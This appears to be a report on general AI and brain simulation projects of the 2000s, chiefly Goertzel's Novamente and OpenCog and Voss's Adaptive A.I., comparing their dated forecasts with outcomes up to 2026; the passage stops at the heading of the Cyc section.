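# What became of the general AI and brain simulation projects of the 2000s, and what they show about forecasting AI

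## What the projects of the 2000s set out to do

In the 2000s a few small companies set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. In the same years several research projects, some of them large, set out to simulate the brain in a computer. Their leaders often set dates for these goals, but no project reached its largest goal on time. The AI systems of 2026 came instead from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, without hand-written rules for the task. Most of the earlier projects had set this approach aside. Most of the dates have now passed, so readers can compare what these people expected with what happened and judge how far to trust forecasts about AI.

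### AI around 2005

Most AI researchers in 2005 worked on narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task, such as chess or speech recognition. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to another problem without substantial reprogramming.

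Narrow AI was doing fairly well. In October 2005 five robot vehicles drove a 132-mile course through the Nevada desert. The New York Times article *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (2005) took the race as a sign of recovery in a field that "for decades has overpromised and underdelivered", and attributed the recovery to a move from logic and hand-written rules towards statistics. But the name "AI" still carried a stigma. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh traces the stigma to the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply when the boom ended, and reached its lowest point around 1999.

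Neural networks were further out of favour. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights a little after each example to reduce the network's errors. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recalls in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* that in the mid-2000s interest in the method was at its lowest in decades, and that it was hard to publish papers or recruit graduate students. Many researchers thought it hopeless to train large networks, because training could get stuck where no small change to the weights helped, even though much better settings existed. Bengio has a stake in this story, as one of the few who persisted, but Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM also describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s. Even so, a network developed at Bell Labs was reading digits in commercial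 cheque-reading machines from 1996.

The people who wanted to build general intelligence were a small minority too. Goertzel (2007), an enthusiast who ran the AI company Novamente, made an informal guess in a talk that at least 50 out of 2,000 people at an AI conference (2.5 percent) would now be interested in talking about human-level general intelligence. He counted this as progress, since five years earlier he had seen no workshops or special sessions on the subject at mainstream conferences. Around 40 researchers attended a workshop he helped organise in May 2006, according to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that Wang (2007) still updates. The group started its own conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, complained that other researchers treated general intelligence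 like a perpetual motion machine, although no known law of physics ruled out building general intelligence.

The researchers never settled on one definition of the goal. Goertzel wanted a system that could enter an unfamiliar setting and work out on its own how to reach its aims there, as a person who moves to a new country learns its language and customs. Adams and colleagues adopted a more testable standard from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, who wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. Wang prefers a definition that requires a general system only to be able to try any problem it can represent, even if its strengths are very different from a human's. A machine could plausibly meet one of these definitions years before another, so a date for "AGI" means little without a definition.

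### Designing a mind as software

Some projects tried to design a mind directly. Pennachin and Goertzel did not expect narrow systems to add up to a general one, because the best way to build a mental ability on its own often differs from the best way to build it as part of a whole. They and others therefore started from a cognitive architecture, a hand-designed plan of separate parts, such as memory, reasoning, perception and goals, that were meant to form a mind together.

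Suppose such a system controls a character in a simulated room, and a teacher asks it to fetch a ball. The perception part converts the image into a description such as "ball, under table" and puts it into a shared memory. The goal part holds the request. The reasoning part searches memory for knowledge about balls, tables and reaching, and makes a plan. The character acts, and a learning part stores what worked so that the system handles the next request better. The programmers write the parts and the common format for exchanging information, while most of the knowledge is supposed to come later, from experience and teaching. Adams and colleagues adapted a list of requirements for these architectures, and the first is that a new task must not require anyone to reprogram the system.

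The hard part was getting the pieces to work together. A designer could build the abilities separately and connect them afterwards, but they might not fit. Or the designer could fix the overall plan first and fill in the parts, or start from one core technique and try to extend it to everything else. Every project that Wang classifies starts from an overall plan or a single core technique. Pennachin and Goertzel, who tried to combine several AI methods in Novamente, found that most of the ideas had to be "reinvented" before they would work in a common framework. Adams and colleagues acknowledged, quoting an earlier paper by the AI researchers Laird and Wray, that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the others without losing what it already does. This made it harder to predict a completion date, because a team with half the parts running had no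 good way to tell whether it was halfway to its goal or would have to start again.

### Copying the brain

The other route was to copy the brain. In its most ambitious form, whole brain emulation, researchers would scan one particular brain in fine detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave as that brain does. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the plan after a workshop in Oxford. The plan is attractive because researchers could carry it out without understanding how the brain produces thought. They would need a complete record of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If both were right, running the rules on the record would reproduce the brain's behaviour, including behaviour that nobody can explain.

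Sandberg and Bostrom separate an emulation from a simulation, and they give the distinction a mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The function f describes how the brain's state changes, and g describes its output. A computer model with its own functions F and G simulates the brain if, from a matching starting state and the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The strict version is too demanding because brains are probably chaotic, and in a chaotic system a tiny initial difference grows until the two histories no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the random noise in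 the brain.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain with the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

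The large brain projects of the 2000s instead set out to build brain simulations. In the rest of this report, a brain simulation is a computer model of neurons and their connections built from average biological data. Even a perfect one would therefore represent a typical brain and contain no individual's memories. Markram (2006), who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, planned to begin with a neocortical column, a cylinder of cortex about 0.5 mm wide and 1.5 mm high that contains about 10,000 neurons in a two-week-old rat. His team would measure real neurons from many slices of tissue, work out the statistics for each type, generate as many artificial neurons of each type as the column needed, fit their electrical behaviour to recordings, and connect them in the measured proportions. Markram hoped to simulate the whole brain eventually and to study how intelligence emerges.

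Copying the brain looks almost certain to work eventually, as Goertzel conceded, because the brain works, but it depends on advances in neuroscience. A software design might succeed much sooner, or its designers might not be clever enough to make it work. Forecasters can at least measure progress on the brain route. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists scanning resolution and simulation speed as clearer milestones than the ambiguous tests of ability used in AI.

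### AI in December 2026

The strongest AI systems of December 2026 are large neural networks whose abilities come mainly from training rather than from a hand-designed plan of a mind. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI. Some researchers argue that these systems are already AGI, and Wang mentions this view but does not share it. Nilsson's standard, that machines could do most paid work, is harder to meet, and nobody has shown that they could. Brain simulation is much further from its goal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, by September 2025 researchers had complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but no method could record the individual signals of more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

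People who forecast the progress of deep learning usually start from computing power. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. Blue Brain's first supercomputer had a peak speed of 22.4 trillion FLOPS, so it would have performed about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a full day at that speed. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from a quarter of the operations, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁴. A scaling law is a fitted curve that shows how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. A common form is L = E + aC⁻ᵇ, where L is the error, C the compute, E a floor below which the error does not fall, and a and b positive numbers fitted to earlier training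 runs. The curve predicts a model's error, but not how low that error must be for the model to do a given job.

### How to record a forecast

Many forecasts about AI are too vague to judge right or wrong. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, complained in a class published by Edge (2015) that well-known pundits describe vivid futures without conditions, a time frame or a likelihood. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for studies of how accurate long-range forecasts had been but could learn little from them, partly because of vague wording.

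A usable record of a forecast includes who made it and when, what exactly was to happen, by what date and on what condition, how success would be measured, and the result. The exact goal is often hard to identify. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, cite an author who predicted an AI "Omega point" for 2040, which nobody can check without first working out what would count as one. They also warn against strengthening or weakening a claim depending on whether one likes it.

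A forecast's condition matters as much as its date. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition, such as enough funding, is met. If the funding never comes, the outcome counts neither for nor against the forecast. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* explains that a forecast giving an event a 25 percent chance is not wrong just because the event happens. Judging such probabilities requires many forecasts. It takes roughly a hundred outcomes to distinguish a forecaster whose "70 percent" events happen 70 percent of the time from one whose events happen 60 percent of the time. The AGI projects of the 2000s provide far fewer outcomes than that.

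A project forecast is a claim that a named team will reach a goal by a given date, while a field forecast is a claim that someone will, by some method. Goertzel made both in the same talk.

| | Project forecast | Field forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Who and when | Goertzel, talk published in early 2007 | Goertzel, same talk |
| Goal | AGI from his own Novamente project | "Powerful AGI" by computer science methods, from anybody |
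| Date | Five years on, so about 2011 or 2012 | 2020 |
| Condition | Enough funding, and "everything went right" | A concerted effort to fund the area |
| Likelihood | It "could happen" | It "could quite possibly" happen |
| Measure of success | None given | None given |
| Result | No AGI from Novamente by 2012 | No AGI by the end of 2020, but large advances soon after |

Goertzel's forecast for the project failed, although the second half of its condition would excuse almost any failure, since something has always gone wrong in a failed project. His forecast for the field also missed, but by much less. Six years after his date, machines do a large part of the intellectual work he had in mind, and this came from computer science rather than neuroscience. He guessed around 2040 for the brain route, which is still to come. Pennachin and Goertzel had also allowed that AGI might arrive "by methods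 totally unrelated to those described here". The two forecasts need to be judged separately, because Novamente's failure doesn't make Goertzel's dates for the field worthless, and the field's progress was other people's work.

The same distinction matters when people forecast from past failures. They choose a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, and look at its base rate, the share of those cases that succeeded. Armstrong and colleagues note that people who argue this way rarely justify their choice of cases. Even with well-chosen cases, the kind of forecast matters. Suppose twenty teams have promised AGI within ten years and all have failed. That is a good reason to doubt the twenty-first team, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anybody will succeed, because a forecast about the field comes true if any team succeeds, including one that nobody thought to put on the list.

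## Case record: Novamente and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel's attempt to build a general AI left an unusually full record, because he wrote and spoke about it for decades and often gave dates. In the blog post *what would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel (2010) traced the design to about 1996. His company Webmind, which had more than 120 employees, ran a 45-person AGI research team between 1998 and 2001. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked there. Novamente, a much smaller consulting firm, began rebuilding the design in 2001. The open-source project OpenCog continued the work from 2008, and a rewritten version, OpenCog Hyperon, is still in development.

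### The design

*Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal* (Goertzel, 2013) briefly describes the mature design, which Goertzel named CogPrime. The proposal is public because the US Justice Department released it among its files on Epstein. CogPrime is built around the Atomspace, a shared store of knowledge in the form of a hypergraph. A hypergraph is a network in which a single link can join three or more nodes, rather than only two as in an ordinary graph, so one link can represent a whole statement such as "the teacher gave the ball to the dog". The nodes and links also carry numerical weights that represent, for example, how likely a statement is and how much it matters at the moment. Several programs work on this store at once, each reading what the others have written.

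Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) handle factual knowledge, reasoning with probabilities instead of plain true and false. Suppose the system has estimated how often round red things (A) are balls (B), and how often balls roll (C). It can then estimate how often round red things roll:

P(C|A) = P(C|B) · P(B|A) + P(C|not B) · [1 − P(B|A)]

where P(C|not B) = [P(C) − P(B) · P(C|B)] / [1 − P(B)].

The first term covers the round red things that are balls, and the second covers the rest. If 90 percent of round red things are balls, 95 percent of balls roll, 10 percent of all objects are balls and 20 percent of all objects roll, the formula gives about 0.87. It assumes that among balls, and among things that are not balls, being round and red makes no difference to the chance of rolling. That assumption is often false, and small errors can build up over a long chain of such steps.

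MOSES is a program that learns procedures by a kind of evolution. It generates many small programs, scores each one on the task, estimates statistically which features the good ones share, and uses that estimate to generate the next batch. Both kinds of learning can branch in too many directions to follow them all, so a system called Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) rations the effort. Items in the store gain units of an internal currency when they prove useful and lose units for staying active, which concentrates computing time on a small part of memory.

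Goertzel expected intelligence to come from these parts helping one another, which he called cognitive synergy. If logical inference got stuck on how to reach a ball behind a wall, the system could convert the relevant facts into a form MOSES could use, run MOSES to search for a procedure, and store the result where PLN could reason about it. In his 2007 talk, Goertzel emphasized a process he called map formation. When the system detects that it keeps using the items "cat", "mouse", "tail" and "furry" together, it creates a new item that stands for the group. He thought that a system that did the same with patterns in its own behaviour would form a model of itself, and that reflective awareness could develop from that model.

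A human teacher taught Novamente in a simulated world built on a video game engine. Novamente controlled a humanoid character, and the teacher controlled a second character and could type to Novamente in a chat window. Around the start of 2007, the lessons were games of fetch and tests of whether the system remembered that a hidden object still existed. Goertzel took the order of lessons from Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who described child development as a series of stages. The system would pass from an infantile stage to concrete and then abstract reasoning, and finally to full understanding of itself. Goertzel placed Novamente at the infantile stage and wanted it to master each stage before starting the next.

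Goertzel reported in the 2007 talk that his team had implemented about 40 percent of the design, but he pointed out in 2010 that 40 percent of a brain does not give 40 percent of a brain's abilities. If the intelligence appears only when all the parts work together, weak results from an incomplete system are not evidence for or against the design. Goertzel and his funders had little other evidence by which to judge it.

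### The dated forecasts

The earliest forecast in the record is a 2006 talk by Goertzel titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The singularity is the point at which AI passes human intelligence and goes on to improve itself. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Goertzel recalled the talk at that year's Singularity Summit and said he had seven years left, but added that the ten years had assumed a real effort.

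Goertzel's later dates come from three sources. *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* (Al-Sibai) covers a conference speech he gave in early 2024. TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’* is an interview from later that year. *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026) is his own article.

| Made | Goal, with any condition | Date | Years remaining | Result by December 2026 |
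|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Positive singularity, given a real effort | 2016 | 10 | Missed |
| Early 2007 | Artificial infant from Novamente, given "a bit more funding" | About 2008 | 1 | Goertzel was still seeking money for a virtual toddler in 2010 |
| Early 2007 | AGI from Novamente, given enough funding and no setbacks | About 2012 | 5 | Missed |
| Early 2007 | Powerful AGI from anybody, given a concerted funding effort | 2020 | 13 | Missed |
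| 2009 | Positive singularity, same caveat as in 2006 | 2016 | 7 | Missed |
| October 2010 | "AGI toddler" from OpenCog, given about $25 million | Five years after funding, perhaps three to eight | 5 | No toddler |
| 2011 | Full human-level AGI, the goal of OpenCog's roadmap | 2019–2021 | 8–10 | Missed |
| December 2013 | Human-level AI from OpenCog, given $80 million and 80 staff | About 2021 | 8 | Missed |
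| Early 2024 | Human-level AGI from anybody | 2029 or 2030, possibly 2027 | 5–6 | Open |
| Late 2024 | Human-level AGI from anybody | 2027–2029 | 3–5 | Open |
| January 2026 | Human-level AGI from anybody | 2027–28 | 1–2 | Open |

In the seven years from 2006 to 2013, Goertzel's estimate of the time remaining fell by only two years, from ten to eight. The real slip was larger, because the 2006 estimate was for a singularity, a more demanding goal than the human-level AI he forecast in 2013. In 2009, however, he kept to the date he had given in 2006.

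Until 2013, Goertzel's forecasts were mostly about his own project and depended on funding. His recent ones are about the whole field and have no funding condition. The forecast date is also getting closer instead of receding, and the time remaining fell by about four years in the two years to January 2026. Other companies' language models account for at least part of this change. Goertzel told TechRadar that "things are going fast" while his own project was still rebuilding its software. His recent dates should therefore count as a new set of forecasts, based on different evidence.

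### What OpenCog delivered

OpenCog's 2011 roadmap went through a series of developmental stages, as the Piaget scheme did, and ended with human-level AGI in 2019–2021. The December 2013 proposal described a similar progression in more detail and with nearly the same end date. In the first five years, the team would build a system with the general intelligence of a three- to five-year-old child, which would also be good at practical work such as designing algorithms and analysing genetic data. In the next three years, the team would build an artificial scientist that could rewrite its own algorithms and control a robot well enough to attend and pass college classes. Goertzel expected the second step to be smaller than the first.

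By then OpenCog and its components had been in use for several years, so Goertzel could list results as well as plans.

| Ability in the 2013 plan | What OpenCog had by the end of 2013 | Other teams' deep learning systems by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting in a game-like world | Research prototypes that controlled virtual characters | Reached on at least one hard test, ARC-AGI-3 |
| Conversation | Language tools behind a teaching website and a US government information system; work on a dialogue system had funding | Reached |
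| Writing programs | Small programs that MOSES learned from data | Reached, for many tasks that take a skilled person a day or more |
| Proving theorems | Nothing yet | Reached and passed |
| General intelligence of a young child | No such system | Hard to judge, with no agreed test |
| Working as an independent scientist | No such system | Partly reached, most clearly in mathematics |
| A robot that attends and passes college classes | A research project with a small humanoid robot in 2009 | Not reached |

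The OpenCog results that mattered most to outsiders came from single components. Goertzel credited MOSES and related tools with finding the first genetic basis for chronic fatigue syndrome and accurate diagnostic rules for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. Even if all these claims held up, they would be achievements of narrow AI. He had made the same point in 2007, saying that the pieces his firm used for customers "don't get to the essence" of general intelligence.

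ARC-AGI-3, the test named in the first row, requires skills like those Novamente tried to teach. A program has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal and plan its actions, without instructions in words. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

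Other teams reached these abilities in an order that the roadmap ruled out. Goertzel had planned to give AI a toddler's common sense first, then build mathematical and scientific ability on top of it. But AI systems succeeded at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, as Goertzel noted the following January, when he was still only hoping for robots that could reliably fetch things and open doors. The roadmap was therefore wrong about the order of the stages as well as their dates. An observer in 2020 who used the stages to judge how close anybody was to AGI would have looked for an artificial three-year-old, found none, and probably concluded that systems able to do advanced mathematics were a long way off.

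### Whether money was the obstacle

Goertzel has blamed a lack of money for much of the delay. In early 2019 he conceded that OpenCog had attracted less funding and progressed more slowly than he had hoped, but he maintained that the architecture was sound. The shortage was real. Novamente began as a spare-time project, and at the time of the 2007 talk it had only just gained three full-time staff. Its customers, which included the US National Institutes of Health and an Army intelligence command, paid for pattern mining and language analysis. Goertzel complained that none of them wanted to fund the long and difficult work on a system that could understand itself. As a result, his programmers largely built the parts that were useful to customers.

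He also described a funding problem that any unfashionable project would face. Rich people told him they might pay if they were confident of success, but an AI expert at the local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. A spectacular demonstration might have persuaded them, but he could not build one without the money.

In 2010 Goertzel estimated that a team of 33 people at an average of $130,000 a year would cost about $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover computers and an office. Five years would cost $25 million in an ordinary American city, or as little as $10 million with more staff abroad. The $25 million would have paid only for the toddler-level system, though people sometimes quote it as his price for AGI. In a reply under the post he guessed that the later steps might not take much longer. By 2013 his estimate for the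 child-level system, now with several practical skills added, had risen to $45 million, or about $9 million a year for five years. He put the whole route to human-level AI at $80 million.

If the project mainly lacked money, it should have moved faster when it had more. Webmind is the earliest test of this. A team of 45 that stayed at full size from 1998 to 2001 would have put in at least 135 person-years, not far short of the 165 in the 2010 plan. Goertzel valued that period as prototyping, partly for what it taught him "about what NOT to do". Computers were much slower then and the design was less developed, so Webmind's failure does not prove that the same number of people would have failed in 2010.

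Novamente's progress offers a closer test of whether its team was too small. In the 2007 talk, Goertzel estimated that the artificial infant needed another seven to ten person-years of work, which three full-time people could do in about three years. Yet in October 2010, more than three years later, he still put the implementation at maybe 40 percent complete, the same figure as in the talk. He admitted that the measure was loose, and the design may have grown in the meantime, which would hide some progress. But if the team had only lacked people, it should have got somewhat further through a fixed plan.

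In December 2017, Goertzel's new organisation, SingularityNET, raised $36 million in about a minute by selling digital tokens to the public. The press release, carried by FinSMEs (2017), put total demand at $361 million. Goertzel wrote in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI* that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions". The sum was larger than both his 2010 budget for the toddler and the cheapest version of his 2013 plan. In that plan, he had estimated that moving some of the work to lower-cost countries could divide the $80 million by 3.4, which gives about $24 million.

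However, the money SingularityNET raised also had to pay for an online marketplace for AI services. Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017) explained that buyers would use the tokens to trade services there and to vote on how the marketplace was run. By early 2019 a fair amount of OpenCog development was taking place inside SingularityNET, including work to make the software run at larger scale, but an itemised public account of what the organisation spent on OpenCog is hard to find. The token sale was therefore not a clean trial of the 2010 plan, which called for 33 people to work on one design for five years.

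The forecast still counts against the funding explanation. The five years from January 2018 ended with 2022, and no toddler-level AI had appeared. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) then presented a "mostly from-the-ground-up rewrite" that kept similar principles. If the group's only problem had been too few programmers, it would more likely have extended its existing software. Starting again suggests that the old code could not support the design, which is a technical problem, although with more money earlier the group might have found it sooner.

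The 2010 post also contained a technical reason for doubt. Goertzel argued that the system should reach human-level AGI if all the parts worked roughly as expected, and that each part was very likely to do so. He acknowledged that several research problems, each the size of a doctoral thesis, were still unsolved. If there were ten parts, each with an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten would work would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and even then they might not produce intelligence together. Money can raise each part's chance by paying for second attempts, but budgeting only for salaries and an office means treating each part as already close to certain to work.

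In 2019 Goertzel compared his position with that of the people who invented neural networks. They too had failed to get the money and progress they hoped for in the 1960s and early 1970s, but their approach succeeded decades later, with suitable hardware. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a design because it has long been short of money. It is weaker support for forecasts that gave dates, since an inventor who promised success within ten years in 1965 would still have been wrong. Neural networks had also begun to do useful work well before they attracted large investments, for example in the cheque readers of the 1990s. OpenCog's components did useful work separately, but its central idea was that they would achieve much more together, and it still had no comparable success to support that idea.

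### Goertzel's judgement on deep learning, and Hyperon in 2026

Goertzel's case for his own design rested partly on his low opinion of deep neural networks. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) relayed an interview in which he said they had achieved amazing things, but expected the approach to "run out of steam fairly soon". He thought this would push researchers towards general systems and set off an AGI revolution.

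The first part of that forecast was wrong. Over the following six years deep learning produced most of the abilities in his 2013 plan, and researchers did not need to abandon it to work on general systems. By September 2026 some prominent people thought deep learning had achieved AGI. The AGI Society recorded that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had declared that "AGI has arrived", and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said of AGI, "I do think we're there". The society objected that neither man had given a definition or a test. The objection is fair, though not from a neutral source, since Info-Tech Research Group lists Goertzel as the society's leader.

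Goertzel also holds a narrower view that has held up better. He told TechRadar in 2024 that large language models could be part of an AGI, alongside systems for logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, and in January 2026 he still thought that scaling up current models "likely won't" be enough. The ARC-AGI-3 scores give this some support. The same model's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when the surrounding software let it keep its earlier reasoning, so better memory can much improve a network without making it larger. But the software preserved only the network's own reasoning. It didn't add the logic engine or evolving programs that distinguish Goertzel's design from everyone else's. Whether AGI needs them is still an open question. It is also unclear whether scaling alone would have been enough, because AI companies have improved their training methods while making their models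 larger.

Goertzel deserves credit for another forecast in the January 2026 article. He expected AI to contribute that year to long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, possibly including the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems by the end of the year. He was forecasting twelve months ahead, based on what other people's systems could already do.

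Hyperon is still at an early stage. The ASI Alliance, a group of blockchain and AI organisations that includes SingularityNET, released Alpha 1 at the Web Summit in Lisbon in late 2025, and this seems to be the latest public version. Goertzel said its main advances were a much faster Atomspace and a programming language, MeTTa, and that there was "still work to be done". The software ran quickly on sparse, pattern-heavy tasks, and later modules were to add support for denser workloads. These are tools for building an AGI, and the announcement included no system with a toddler's abilities. In January 2026 Goertzel listed Hyperon as one of many alternatives to scaling, alongside the AI researcher Yann LeCun's work, and his forecast of 2027–28 would come true if any of them succeeded.

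## Case records: other general AI ventures of the 2000s

OpenCog is only one case, and anyone who wanted to show that AGI forecasts fail could easily find a few more failures. It is fairer to start from lists of projects written before the results were known.

### Choosing the cases

The best such list is the table of contents of *Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2007 book in which Wang and others described their designs. Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin wanted work "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". Of the twelve chapters, one is an overview and two are by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, so the book covers ten authors or teams. Some were writing software, and others worked on theory, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly.

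It is harder to calculate a survival rate from other lists. AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Papers*, the programme of the field's first conference, lists 50 papers, not projects, and Goertzel wrote or co-wrote five of them. Wang's online list, last updated in February 2026, covers 13 projects, including ChatGPT. He removes projects that become inactive, such as John Pollock's OSCAR, which was on the 2008 programme, so a survival rate calculated from his current list would be 100 percent.

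Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum tried to identify every active AGI project for their *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, and found 72. Of 70 projects active in 2017, 57 were still active three years later, a loss of about 7 percent a year. An earlier version of the survey had found 45 projects in 2017, so it missed at least 25. Most of the newly found projects were small or medium-sized companies. A small company that closed without publishing anything would probably appear in neither survey, so the surveys overstate how often projects survived.

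At least two of the ten authors and teams in the 2007 book, Goertzel and Peter Voss, set dates for reaching AGI with their own projects, and both have missed every date that has passed so far. Other contributors may have given dates elsewhere. At least four of the ten lines of work continue in some form. OpenCog, AIXI and Wang's own NARS are on Wang's 2026 list, and Voss still runs a company, though it is not among the 72 projects in the survey. Cyc, a much older project that was not in the book, also missed its dates and survives. At least three ventures therefore set dates, none met them, and three still exist, so missing a deadline evidently did little to close a project.

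These dates were at the optimistic end even among believers in general AI. In the preface to the book containing Wang's chapter, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that the serious estimates they had heard ranged from five or ten years to centuries. They also conceded that no chapter offered a complete solution.

The table lists the main cases. Cyc and Numenta are there because they were prominent at the time, although neither was in the book.

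| Venture | Method | Goal, with date if known | Main source of money | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive A.I. (2001) | A small program that learns from its senses | AGI by 2008–2011 | Call-centre software | About 12 staff, still aiming for AGI |
| Cyc (1984) | Common sense entered by hand | Human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001 | Companies and US government agencies | Commercial software |
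| Numenta (2005) | Software based on a theory of the cortex | Human-level AI | Private investment | Narrow products and continuing research |
| Singularity Institute (2000) | A program that improves its own design | Self-improving AI | Donations | Plan dropped in the 2000s |
| NARS | Reasoning with too little knowledge and time | A thinking machine, no date | University research | Active |
| LIDA | Psychological theories turned into software | A general model of the mind, no date | University research | Active |

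### Adaptive A.I.: paying for AGI with call-centre software

Peter Voss listed a software company on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange and sold his stake in 1993, then spent years studying intelligence before he started Adaptive A.I. in 2001, according to Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss [Part 2]*. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, proposed to program only the ability to learn and let the system acquire the rest. He wanted to reach animal-level intelligence first and add language and logic later, because he believed human thought needed only modest additions to what animals can do.

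In his design, sensors convert a scene into a list of numbers for features such as an object's size, colour and speed. The program compares the list with its stored patterns, each with a margin of tolerance. If the list falls within the margin of an old pattern, the program adjusts that pattern slightly. Otherwise it stores a new one. It occasionally deletes patterns that have proved unimportant. It links patterns that occur close together in time or space, so that seeing one makes it readier to recognise the other. It learns which actions to take, either from a teacher or by trial and error.

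The prototype ran on a single PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. Voss planned to test it in simulated worlds on three tasks: watching a security panel, naming at least a hundred objects, and finding a way through a maze. He acknowledged that other programs had done such things many times, but his system was to do all three without task-specific programming, which would have been a fair test of generality.

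In a lecture on 10 December 2005, Voss (2006) said he thought AGI would arrive in less than ten years, because "no fundamental technology still needs to be invented". He added that his own company projected three to six years, or between the end of 2008 and the end of 2011. Both forecasts failed. He attached no funding condition to either, although in 2002 he had expected the step up to human level to need "very substantial resources".

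The money was to come from customers of the Smart Action Company, which Voss founded in 2008 or 2009 (accounts differ) to automate telephone calls for businesses. Capacity (2024), a customer-support software company, announced its purchase of the company in July 2024, and Dallas Innovates' *Fort Worth’s SmartAction, Provider of AI‑Powered Virtual Agents to Contact Centers* reported that the terms were not public.

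The arrangement was less successful as a way to pay for AGI. In an undated interview, Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*, Voss complained of "tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow", because writing human knowledge into a program by hand gets good results sooner and more cheaply than waiting for the program to learn. He had set up a separate research company to escape this pressure, but he faced it again there. Voss says in *The Secret is Out* that his team had a promising AGI prototype around 2019, then turned it into a call-centre product by adding many hand-written rules for language and business. The commercial technology has earned more than $100 million in revenue. When the team returned to AGI in late 2024, it began by removing those rules.

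Voss blames the lack of progress partly on other people's choices. *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) said there had been "little demonstrable progress" towards AGI in the 20 years since the term was coined, a period that includes all of Voss's own work. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) suggested that no project had combined the right theory with enough money. That could be true, but it would excuse almost any failure, as would Goertzel's condition that everything go right.

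In the same paper, Voss and Jovanović argue that large language models are extremely unlikely to become AGI with minor enhancements. They point out that the models learn almost everything before anyone uses them, and that training them on new tasks can damage old skills. They also write that the models "fundamentally lack robust reasoning" because they work from correlations. The claim about reasoning has held up poorly, now that AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The point about learning is stronger, since a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. But a fixed network can still adapt within a task if it keeps notes on what it has tried. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI systems in unfamiliar environments.

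Voss's latest roadmap, from about the start of 2026, aims at a system that runs on one ordinary computer and can learn any mental task that an educated remote worker can. He reports that it has reached the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old after less than ten person-years of work, though the roadmap includes no test scores. In a February 2026 talk, advertised in FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), he still presented the system as on its way to human level. He expects adult-level AGI in 18 to 24 months if he can hire about 50 more people, which he may not be able to afford. In 2005 he had estimated three to six years.

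### Cyc: common sense by hand

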